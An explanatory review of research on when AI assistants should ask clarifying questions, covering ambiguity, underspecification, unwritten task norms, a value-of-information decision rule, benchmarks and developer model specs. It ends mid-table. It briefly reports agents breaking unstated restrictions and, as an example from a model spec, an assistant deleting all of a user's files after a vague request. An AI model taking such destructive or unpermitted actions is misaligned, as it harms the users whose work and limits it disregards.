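# Whether AI Assistants Ask Clarifying Questions and Learn Implicit Task Norms

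## What a request leaves out and what an assistant can do about it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. These descriptions are nearly always incomplete. People write to assistants much as they ask a colleague for a favour, counting on the colleague to know the office and to notice when something seems wrong. Researchers study two abilities that could make up for what requests leave out. The first is asking clarifying questions, which ask the user what a request means or for information it lacks. The second is learning implicit task norms, which are requirements that apply to a task even though the request does not state them.

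Suppose an office worker tells her AI assistant, "Send Dana the Q3 revenue before the meeting." The assistant can read her mail, her calendar and a shared folder. The company keeps two revenue figures, gross (everything it billed) and net (what remains after refunds and discounts). Her calendar shows meetings with Dana on Tuesday and Thursday, and the final figures for the quarter arrive on Wednesday. Everyone on the finance team copies the controller, who manages the company's accounts, on any email with figures in it, but nobody has written that rule down.

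### The kinds of gap

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible meanings. "Revenue" could mean gross or net here, and either reading produces a good email, but with a different number. A request is underspecified when it has one meaning but lacks information the assistant needs to carry it out correctly. "Before the meeting" sets a deadline but doesn't specify which meeting, so the assistant can't tell whether to send a provisional figure now or wait for the final one. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026), a method for removing information from long office and programming tasks, likewise distinguishes ambiguous requests, where each reading could satisfy the user, from underspecified ones, where the task will probably fail until the assistant gets the missing information.

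*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification formally. A problem consists of a set of variables, the rules that connect them, the values already known, and a target variable Y. Y is known if it has the same value in every assignment that fits the rules and the known values. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified. The degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest number of further variables that would be enough to determine Y, whatever their values turned out to be. For example, let Y be the latest time at which the assistant may send the email. If Y depends only on which meeting the worker had in mind, k = 1 and one question is enough. If it also depends on how long Dana needs to read the figures, k = 2 and a single question leaves the deadline open.

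This k describes the worst case. In an example from the same work, a player knows that an animal can swim and must work out whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Separating all four takes three facts (gills, eggs, feathers), so k = 3, but a player who first asks about gills and hears "yes" knows it is the shark after one question.

A request runs into a contradiction when two instructions that apply to it cannot both be followed. If a notice in the shared folder forbids anyone to circulate Q3 figures until the board has seen them on Friday, the assistant cannot send the figures before either meeting and obey the notice. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had annotators plant 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks, of which 42% were missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. One task is to count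 "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones. The researchers call each gap a blocker, because an agent must resolve it before it can complete the task correctly. The percentages reflect how the annotators built the test, so they don't measure how often such gaps occur in ordinary work.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats words with two possible referents as one type of underspecification, so by its definition "the meeting" and "revenue" would both be underspecified.

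Researchers studying question answering met this problem early. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each. In the two portions of the data that two workers annotated and a third checked, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer. Min and colleagues call these questions ambiguous, while Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, describe them as underspecified. A typical example is when the first Harry Potter film came out, which seems clear but has two plausible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

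The wording of a request may not show that anything is wrong with it, and how many gaps people find depends partly on how hard they look. When only one worker annotated each question, 47% of the questions were marked as having several answers. Min and colleagues wanted a system to return every answer, each with a rewritten question that it fits. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead supplied a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions, so that the user could pick the reading. Listing every answer is easy when there are only two dates. The office assistant could also do this for the revenue, by sending Dana both figures with labels, but not for the deadline, because it has to send the email at some particular time.

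### Norms

The missing copy to the controller is a different kind of gap, because the request is not ambiguous on this point and nothing in it looks unfinished. Copying the controller is an implicit task norm. Some implicit task norms are easy to find. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor. The user expects the assistant to remove the internal remarks about pricing first, and an assistant that reads the thread can work this out. Other norms are written in a handbook or a style guide. An unwritten norm is an implicit task norm that nobody has written down, so it shows only in what people do and what they object to.

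Even a simple norm has parts that its short form leaves out. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), which concerns the conventions of software projects, divides a norm into four parts: the behaviour it governs, the material it applies to, the condition that activates it, and any exception. For the finance team, the behaviour is copying the controller and the material is email with figures in it. The condition might be that the email leaves the team, and the exception might be drafts. A newcomer who has learned only "copy the controller" will eventually copy her on emails that contain no figures.

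*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions rather than physical obstacles. A sanction is a visible negative reaction to a breach, such as a reprimand or exclusion. The mail program will send Dana the figures without a copy to the controller and show no error message, so the only evidence that something went wrong is what the controller does next. But as *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out, people often punish a breach with silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, without making clear which rule was broken. A curt reply from the controller could concern the missing copy, the provisional number or the tone of the email.

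### What the user could supply

If the assistant asked, the worker could easily answer "net" and "Thursday". The contradiction is harder, since she may have no authority to overrule the notice, and the right person to ask is whoever posted it. Asking works for gaps the assistant can notice, but the norm isn't one of them. The worker would name the controller at once if asked whether anyone else should get a copy. But she would never think to mention it, because no colleague has ever needed telling, and the assistant has no particular reason to ask that question instead of a hundred others.

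People also leave things out because they do not yet know that those things matter. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. In 203 cases, a junior researcher reworded a question after receiving an answer, and in 176 of these the final wording added information. The first wording most often omitted the question's scope, such as a period or a population (45%). It lacked precise technical terms in 37% of cases and preferences about the answer in 33%, with some overlap. Three people are a small sample, and the method catches only omissions that somebody eventually noticed, so it probably misses the worst ones.

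### What the assistant has to go on

An assistant is built on a language model. Its developers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Through this stage, called pretraining, the model learns language and a great deal of general knowledge, including that companies distinguish gross from net revenue. Further training turns the model into an assistant. People rate its answers, and the training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The model also attempts tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The model doesn't learn from any of this training what the worker's own finance team does.

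An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a search engine. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which interprets the available information and proposes actions, from the harness, the surrounding program that manages the tools and assembles what the model reads. The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. The two meetings enter the context only when the agent opens the calendar. Before that, nothing in the context shows that "the meeting" could refer to either of them.

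An assistant loses its context when a session ends, and an ordinary conversation does not change the model itself. If the worker says on Monday "always copy the controller", the assistant can follow that instruction for the rest of the session. In a new session on Tuesday, it will not have the instruction unless the harness saved a note of it and puts that note back into the context.

### Five responses

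When a request leaves something out, the assistant can ask. The worker can answer "Net or gross? And do you mean Tuesday or Thursday?" in a few seconds. The main drawback is the interruption, and if she is away from her desk, the email is delayed. Not every gap justifies that. Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks, ran agents on them, and sorted the gaps by whether they made agents fail consistently, made the outcome vary from run to run, or made no difference. How the email to Dana should open belongs in the last group.

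The assistant can instead look up the answer. If last quarter's email to Dana gave the net figure, that is good evidence for this quarter, and the worker only has to wait a little while the assistant finds it. But the precedent may be out of date, or the search may turn up several candidates and no way to choose between them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues made it unclear which entities or sources a task referred to. Their agents processed about 181,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, compared with 107,000 when the task was fully specified, yet their success rate fell from 76.5% to 27.8%. The researchers suggest that much of the extra reading may have come from finding and comparing candidate sources, but evidently this did not often lead the agents to the right one.

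A stated assumption fills the gap with the assistant's own guess and tells the user what it assumed: "I sent the net figure, taking it that you meant Thursday's meeting." The worker has to read and check the note. This is well worth the effort for a draft, but once Dana has the email, the correction comes late. Stating the guess also doesn't make it any better. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, and in three of their four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap. The agents may well have recognised the gap mainly where the user's intention was hardest to guess, so this result doesn't show that stating the assumption caused the loss. Wen and colleagues also lean towards this explanation.

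An assistant makes a silent assumption when it guesses without saying so. This takes the least effort of any response if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the worker may not find out until Dana has put gross revenue on a slide and everyone else has read it as net. The worker also cannot tell whether the assistant chose between two readings or noticed only one.

Some omissions cause damage that is harder for the user to see. Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks on five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses each. When the request left out its goal, agents completed only 13.8% of runs, and the user could see that the work was unfinished. When the request left out the restrictions on what the agent was allowed to do, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions. But they complied with the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, and in no run did they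 both complete the task and comply. The test was severe because it held agents to rules that the request no longer stated and left their questions unanswered. Still, the controller's copy is the same type of gap, because the email goes out on time with the right number and the worker has every reason to think the job is done.

Finally, the assistant can abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know. An assistant that replies "I can't tell which figure you want, so I have sent nothing" has done no harm, but the worker still has the whole task to do. That is a poor result for a routine email. It is a much better one when an action is hard to undo and nobody is available to resolve the uncertainty, as with the notice that forbids circulation.

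Most of these responses work only if the assistant notices the gap. It cannot ask about the controller, or state an assumption about her, if it never thinks of copying her. Looking through old emails to Dana is the exception, since an assistant that opened them to find out about net and gross might see the controller's name on every one.

An assistant can guess wrong about a request without hallucinating, that is, without presenting as fact something that is false or that its sources do not support. If it cannot open the revenue file and writes "$4.2 million" anyway, it has hallucinated. If it copies the gross figure correctly from the accounts and sends it without comment, every statement in the email is true, but it has silently assumed that the worker wanted gross revenue. It would be hallucinating if it also told Dana that the worker had asked for gross revenue, because she never did.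 Wen and colleagues found that taking details out of a question clearly reduced how well the reports met the asker's needs. Yet for the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly, so a user who checked the references would not have noticed the problem.

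## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

An assistant that has noticed a gap in a request still has to decide whether to ask about it. Suppose its best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and a question costs her c. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the answer settles the matter. So the assistant should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

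Suppose that only the revenue figure in the email to Dana is in doubt, and the assistant assigns a probability of p = 0.8 to net. Correcting a wrong figure after Dana gets it takes 30 minutes, while reading and answering a question takes the worker 2 minutes. Guessing leads to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of rework on average, so the assistant should ask. The two options take the same time on average when p = 1 − 2/30, or about 0.933, and above that the assistant should guess.

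Now suppose the worker wants only a draft, which she will read before sending, so she loses just 5 minutes if a figure is wrong. Guessing then loses 1 minute on average, less than asking would, so the assistant should guess and state its assumption. Stating it matters because L is only 5 minutes if she catches the mistake. Suppose a mistake she misses reaches Dana and loses 30 minutes, as before. If she would catch one wrong figure in five without a note, the average loss from a wrong guess is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 minutes. The average loss over all guesses, right or wrong, is then 5 minutes, and the assistant should ask instead of guessing silently. If a note lets her catch nine in ten, the average loss from a wrong guess falls to 7.5 minutes and the average over all guesses falls to 1.5, plus the few seconds it takes to read the note.

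The left side of the inequality is the value of information, the expected improvement in outcome from learning an answer before acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace the idea to decision theorists of the 1960s. It is the difference between the expected outcomes of the best action with the answer and the best action without it. Without the answer, sending net wastes 6 minutes on average and sending gross wastes 0.8 × 30 = 24, so net is the better choice. With the answer, the assistant sends the right figure and wastes no time, so the answer is worth 6 minutes.

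An answer is worth nothing if it could not change what the assistant does. It is worth little if the assistant has a safe way to cover both readings. If the assistant could send Dana both figures with labels, at the price of one extra minute of her time, a 2-minute question would not pay for itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that, for an assistant that always picks the best action in light of what it has heard, the value of an answer is never negative. The only reason not to ask is what the question costs. (The same comparison, with a penalty for a wrong answer in place of rework, covers the choice between answering a factual question and abstaining.)

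### Extending the rule

Users don't always give a useful answer. The worker may reply "whatever we normally send", or not reply at all. If asking resolves the uncertainty with probability q, and the assistant otherwise acts on its guess, the value of asking falls to q(1 − p)L. In the running example that is 6q minutes, so the 2-minute question is worth asking only if q is above one third.

When a request has several gaps, deciding whether to ask is harder because the value of one answer can depend on another. Suppose the figure and the meeting are both open, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and any mistake means 6 minutes of rewriting. If the assistant guesses both, it has a 75% chance of making a mistake, which means 4.5 minutes of rewriting on average. Asking about one takes 2 minutes and leaves an average of 3 minutes of rewriting, for a total of 5. Asking about both takes 4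 minutes and avoids any rewriting. Asking both questions is therefore the best choice, but an assistant that evaluates questions one at a time would ask neither, because asking only one is worse than guessing both. Putting both questions in one message saves more time, since the worker has to stop only once.

Irreversible actions raise L, often by a lot. Suppose the worker says "delete the old Q3 files", there is no backup, and deleting the wrong folder would destroy fifty hours of work. L is then 3,000 minutes, and the break-even probability is 0.9993. An assistant that is 99% sure which folder she means should still ask, because guessing loses 30 minutes of work on average.

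When the answer may be in the files, the assistant can search first and ask only if the search fails. If a search takes time s and succeeds with probability r, searching first is better than asking straight away when rc > s. Suppose looking through old emails takes half a minute while the worker waits. If it finds a clear precedent 70% of the time, the worker loses 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 minutes on average, against 2 for asking. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the average loss is 2.1 minutes, so asking straight away is better. These figures assume the precedent is correct, which is generous given how little the extra reading helped the agents in *AM-Bench*.

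One answer can also help with many tasks. In the draft example, knowing which figure to use saves a minute, but asking takes two. If the worker needs a similar draft every week for a quarter, the same answer saves about 13 minutes, as long as the assistant retains it.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on how accurately the assistant estimates p. Suppose it estimates 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8. It guesses because it expects to lose only 1.5 minutes on average, but the true expected loss is 6 minutes, 4 more than if it had asked. Underconfidence does much less harm in this example. If the assistant estimates 0.8 when the true probability is 0.95, it asks a question that takes 2 minutes, half a minute more than the expected loss from guessing. When mistakes waste much more time than questions, it is safer to underestimate p than to overestimate it.

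A worse problem arises when the right interpretation is not among those the assistant has considered. "Q3" might mean the third quarter of the calendar year or of a financial year that starts in April. An assistant that has considered only net and gross will ask "Net or gross?", be told "net", and send the figure for the wrong quarter with more confidence than before. An open question such as "Which figure do you have in mind?" lets the worker mention the quarter, though it takes longer to answer and she may not think of the quarter either. The assistant never weighs whether to ask about the unwritten norm of copying the controller, because it has not considered that such a norm might exist.

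### Estimating the quantities with a language model

An assistant doesn't start with values for p, L and c. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a procedure, REVOIR, that gets estimates by prompting a language model many times before each decision. It needs no extra training. In their question-answering experiment it works as follows:

1. The model proposes five things the user might mean. It then scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the program rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. These weights act as probabilities.
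2. The model drafts an answer and rates it from 0 to 1 against each of the five meanings. The weighted average is the estimated value of answering now.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question it plays the user five times, once under each meaning, and imagines the reply.
4. After each imagined reply, the model revises its weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average rating, minus the cost of the messages, is the estimated value of asking that question.
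5. If the best question beats answering now, REVOIR asks it and starts again once the user has replied. Otherwise it answers.

REVOIR thus evaluates 25 simulated replies before each decision. When the user can correct a bad answer, it adds the benefit of a possible correction to the value of answering now. It estimates the chance of a correction very roughly, as 1 minus the largest weight, so the estimate is higher when the weights are more spread out.

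Many earlier methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants. This can favour useless questions. Suppose the assistant thinks Dana is equally likely to show the figure on a slide or in a handout. Asking which she will use would yield 1 bit of information, whereas asking about net or gross, where the odds are 80–20, would yield 0.72 bits. An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the slide, although the answer makes no difference to the email.

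The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions from *AmbigQA*, 200 of them held back for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded each final answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer for the user's intended meaning. The alternatives included ReAct, a common way of prompting agents in which the model reasons in writing before each step and decides whether to ask. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, when the conversation ends with the assistant's first answer.

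| Method | Questions per conversation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask (two versions) | 2.4 and 3.3 | 0.449 and 0.451 |
| Ask until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, smallest and largest word budgets | 2.0 and 9.1 | 0.526 and 0.536 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, smallest and largest word budgets | 1.9 and 5.6 | 0.537 and 0.553 |
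| Model shown the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR got more out of each question than the information-gain method, which kept asking long after its answers stopped improving. Its lead over plain ReAct was much smaller on this model. At about four questions per conversation, the two scored almost the same (0.544 and 0.541), and taking the best of 20 ReAct attempts beat both, though it used several times as much computation. REVOIR's advantage was reaching a similar score with half as many questions. It was the best method tested for users who would give up more than 0.008 points of answer score to avoid one question.

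With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers scored higher than every ReAct variant's because ReAct hardly asked anything. When GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort was raised above "low", it asked even fewer questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so flagship assistants may behave differently.

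When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed less help in total. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections combined, while information gain scored 0.58 with 6.9. Without being instructed to, REVOIR came to favor answering and letting the user object, which often takes less effort than asking first. In the simple rule, L is lower when the user can easily correct the assistant.

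The second test, ADAPT, is a text simulation of a kitchen in which an agent carries out tasks such as making an omelette. The user has preferences that the request doesn't mention, such as non-dairy milk, and the score is the share of preferences the agent satisfies. Using Llama-3.1-70B with examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% for users it had no examples of and 59% for users it did. A model fine-tuned to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even a policy of always asking scored about 6 points below REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR scored about the same as always asking (50–52%) but asked one-eleventh as many questions.

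These are good results, but they depend on simulated users. Human annotators who checked the simulation agreed with 72 of 89 decisions to accept or reject an answer and with 41 of 57 grades. In ADAPT, REVOIR also had the benchmark's own scoring formula as its goal, which an assistant in an ordinary kitchen would not have. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss cases like the one above, where two questions are worth asking together but neither is worth asking alone.

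The weakest part is how the tests account for the burden of asking. The question-answering test penalizes a message only if it exceeds a word limit, for example 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the penalty then rises with length. A short question therefore carries no penalty, even if it is badly timed. In ADAPT, each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, because the methods compared with REVOIR did not take such penalties into account. Neither test provides much evidence of how much a question burdens a person at work.

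### What a question costs the user

The 2 minutes in the running example cover only reading and replying. If the question breaks the worker's concentration and she needs another 8 minutes to resume her work, c is 10 minutes and the break-even probability drops from 0.933 to 0.667. The assistant's probability of 0.8 is then above break-even, so it should guess. The right decision therefore depends on how busy she is, which the assistant usually can't see.

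The delay a question causes can be worse than the interruption. Someone who hands an agent a three-hour job before going into a meeting expects to find it finished afterward. If the agent stops after five minutes to ask something, she returns to an unanswered question and still has to wait three hours. The email to Dana has a deadline, so a question that goes unanswered until Thursday evening is worse than either guess.

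Many people also delegate because they don't want to decide. A manager who tells an assistant to pick a restaurant for the team dinner might be happy with any of a dozen places. If the assistant asks about cuisine, then price, then neighbourhood, she ends up doing most of the job herself. Uncertainty about her preferences is high, but L is small because most choices would do, and c is large because she has to work out what she wants before she can reply. Questions that the user would have to research before answering also have a large c.

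Questions can also take too much time in total. If the worker could write the email herself in 5 minutes, answering three 2-minute questions would take her longer than writing it, even if each question looked worthwhile on its own. People who get many questions may also start answering carelessly, which lowers q for the questions that matter. For these reasons, some tests of agents penalize irrelevant questions as well as missed gaps.

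I think this is a strong case against frequent questions, but a weaker one against asking a single question at the start of a task, while the user is still there, about something that would ruin the result if the assistant got it wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but neither gives a formula for when to ask a clarifying question. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants and ask for clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. Anthropic also warns against excessive caution, arguing that failing to help nearly always has a downside.

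Under the decision rule, ambiguity alone doesn't justify a question. Whether a figure is net or gross is just as ambiguous in a draft as in a final email, but only the final email justifies asking. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, so it presumably expects Claude to consider the stakes.

Anthropic uses the term "background desiderata" for implicit task norms. A programmer, for example, probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Anthropic notes that users might not mention such standards even when asked to spell out their goals. A general question about what the user wants would therefore miss many of them, and Claude has to infer them.

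Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines are the weakest kind of default, and context can override them. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask accordingly. This is closer to the decision rule because it has the assistant consider what happens if an assumption is wrong.

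OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, the model should cover all plausible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, as it would by sending Dana both figures. It should check with the user when she might not endorse her request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed. But OpenAI does not want the model to treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

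In one example, reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. In another, reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. The model should ask him one question if he then requests a chocolate fondant, and none if he orders cupcakes for his child's class. The new Spec also covers unstated expectations more directly than before. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a new default on following relevant social norms.

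For autonomous work, OpenAI raises the threshold for asking. In its guide for developers using GPT-6.2 Astra, a model launched on 17 November 2026, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working, and state what it assumed. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model should still stop and ask if the scope of the task changes greatly, if it is blocked, or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. This fits the decision rule well, because an assumption the user can reverse has a small L, a destructive action has a large L, and stopping a long task raises c.

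Some things should still be settled before work starts. Clubic describes, for instance, how the model should propose a budget and a time limit before booking a work trip to London, then keep within them. OpenAI's guide also mentions a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could then draft the rest of the email while it waits for the worker to reply about net or gross, though she still has to read the question. Search Engine Journal notes that developers have to build this tool into their own applications.

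Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI about the new Spec. OpenAI warns in its guide for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Developers who want it to continue have to specify the result they expect and which decisions to leave to the user.

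## Recognising ambiguity and asking about it in conversation

An assistant may fail to ask about an ambiguous request because it does not notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. The user gets an unexplained guess either way, but the remedies differ. The first problem requires better detection, while the second requires giving the assistant a reason to ask. Researchers therefore measure noticing separately from asking.

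### How to measure noticing

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie gave models a definition of ambiguity and a question, and had them label the question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain why, and list the possible interpretations. This is easy to do, but the prompt alerts the model that something may be wrong with the question, which a user's message normally doesn't.

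Researchers can also collect several answers to the same question from a model and check whether they agree. If the model dates the first Harry Potter film to 4 November on some attempts and 16 November on others, the question may well have two readings. Alternatively, researchers can list the candidate meanings and have the model assign each a probability, such as 80% for net revenue and 20% for gross. With either method, they usually summarise the result as entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers, or of probability, that falls on option i. Entropy is zero when everything falls on one option and highest when the options have equal shares. An 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.50 with natural logarithms, equivalent to the 0.72 bits in the earlier example.

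In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) use disagreement between models to label training data without human annotators. Five language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, each answer the same request once. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If four models say 16 November and one says 4 November, the entropy is 0.50. If they split three to two, it is 0.67. The program flags the request when entropy reaches 0.45. Any disagreement among five answers gives an entropy of at least 0.50, so the program flags every request on which the models aren't unanimous.

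Disagreement among the five models is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. They may disagree because one lacks information about the date, or agree because they share an assumption, for instance that "Q3" refers to the calendar year. A separate reasoning model therefore checks whether the request is missing essential information. If its verdict conflicts with the entropy, another model decides. This happened for 52% of the training requests, so the two signals evidently pick up different things. On CLAMBER, a test in which half the requests need a question, models trained on labels from just one signal made the right decision 49% and 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A model trained on the combined labels was right 62% of the time.

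When a request does need a question, DeepSeek-V3 writes three candidates about different missing details and makes up a user's reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with each reply added, and the method picks the question that reduces entropy the most. Suppose the models split three to two on the film's date. If "Premiere or general release?" brings the reply "general release" and all five then give 16 November, entropy falls by 0.67. If "In which country?" leaves a four-to-one split, it falls by only 0.17. Choosing questions this way raised the share that addressed the right missing detail from 43% to 55% on one test. Because the method compares answers, it wouldn't favour asking whether Dana will use a slide or a handout, since the reply wouldn't change the revenue figure. But it ignores how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

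The whole procedure takes up to 25 model calls per request. Yang and colleagues ran it on about 10,000 requests and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results, so that the model decides in a single pass. Its accuracy in deciding whether to ask rose from 55% to 65% on CLAMBER and from 79% to 87% on IN3, a set of vague task instructions. Always asking would do slightly better on IN3, because 88% of its instructions need a question.

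Sampling a single model repeatedly would be a cheaper way to detect ambiguity. In a preliminary check by Yang and colleagues, this flagged 31% of the CLAMBER requests and 34% of the IN3 ones, whereas the five different models flagged 61% and 73%. A model with a strong default reading gives much the same answer every time, which is poor evidence that the user meant the request that way.

### Recognition without questions

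Su and Cardie used the same questions to test whether models recognise ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions at random from *AmbigQA*, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models labelled each question as ambiguous or not. In a separate run, the models responded to each question, and GPT-5-nano checked whether each response contained a clarifying question. The researchers repeated both runs with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The first three columns of figures below are for runs without the passages.

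| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
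| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

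These figures overstate the models' ability to recognise ambiguity, because most models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 68% of the clear questions and 70% of the ambiguous ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, with a gap of about 24 percentage points between the two rates. GPT-4o called 65% of *AmbigQA*'s rewritten questions ambiguous, although each is meant to allow only one interpretation. Some of these false alarms may be real ambiguities that the annotators overlooked. Even so, the better models could partly tell clear questions from ambiguous ones, but their answers showed almost no sign of it.

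The few clarifying questions that models asked were often in response to clear questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked the most, sought clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so noticeably more often when the question was ambiguous (2.3% against 0.2%).

The retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But they made most models less likely to ask, and six of the ten less likely to recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie think the models took the presence of relevant text as a sign that the question was answerable, without checking whether the text supported several answers. An office assistant that opens one file and finds one revenue figure could make the same mistake.

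Models and people also gave different reasons for calling a question ambiguous. The models too often cited a name shared by several people or things, and too rarely cited unclear scope. For example, someone who asks where the fighting took place in the First World War could mean countries, fronts or individual battles.

The test probably overstates the problem in some respects. The prompt told the models to answer the question, which discourages asking. Misreading a trivia question also does little harm. A response that gave both dates for the Harry Potter film would serve the user well, but it would count as answering without asking a clarifying question. The models are also old, with the newest, GPT-4.1, dating from April 2025.

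### Newer models

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) on a task where a wrong guess spoils the result. A person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI partner which pieces to place. The partner can see 24 similar pieces but not the target, so "the pink spiral" may fit two of them without the person realising it. The researchers took about 550 instructions from recorded games, gave each model the conversation up to that point, and had it either place a piece or reply. They ran the test once with pictures of the pieces and once with written descriptions.

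| Model | Asked, pictures | Asked, text | Wrong placements, pictures | Wrong placements, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 47% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 42% | 28% |
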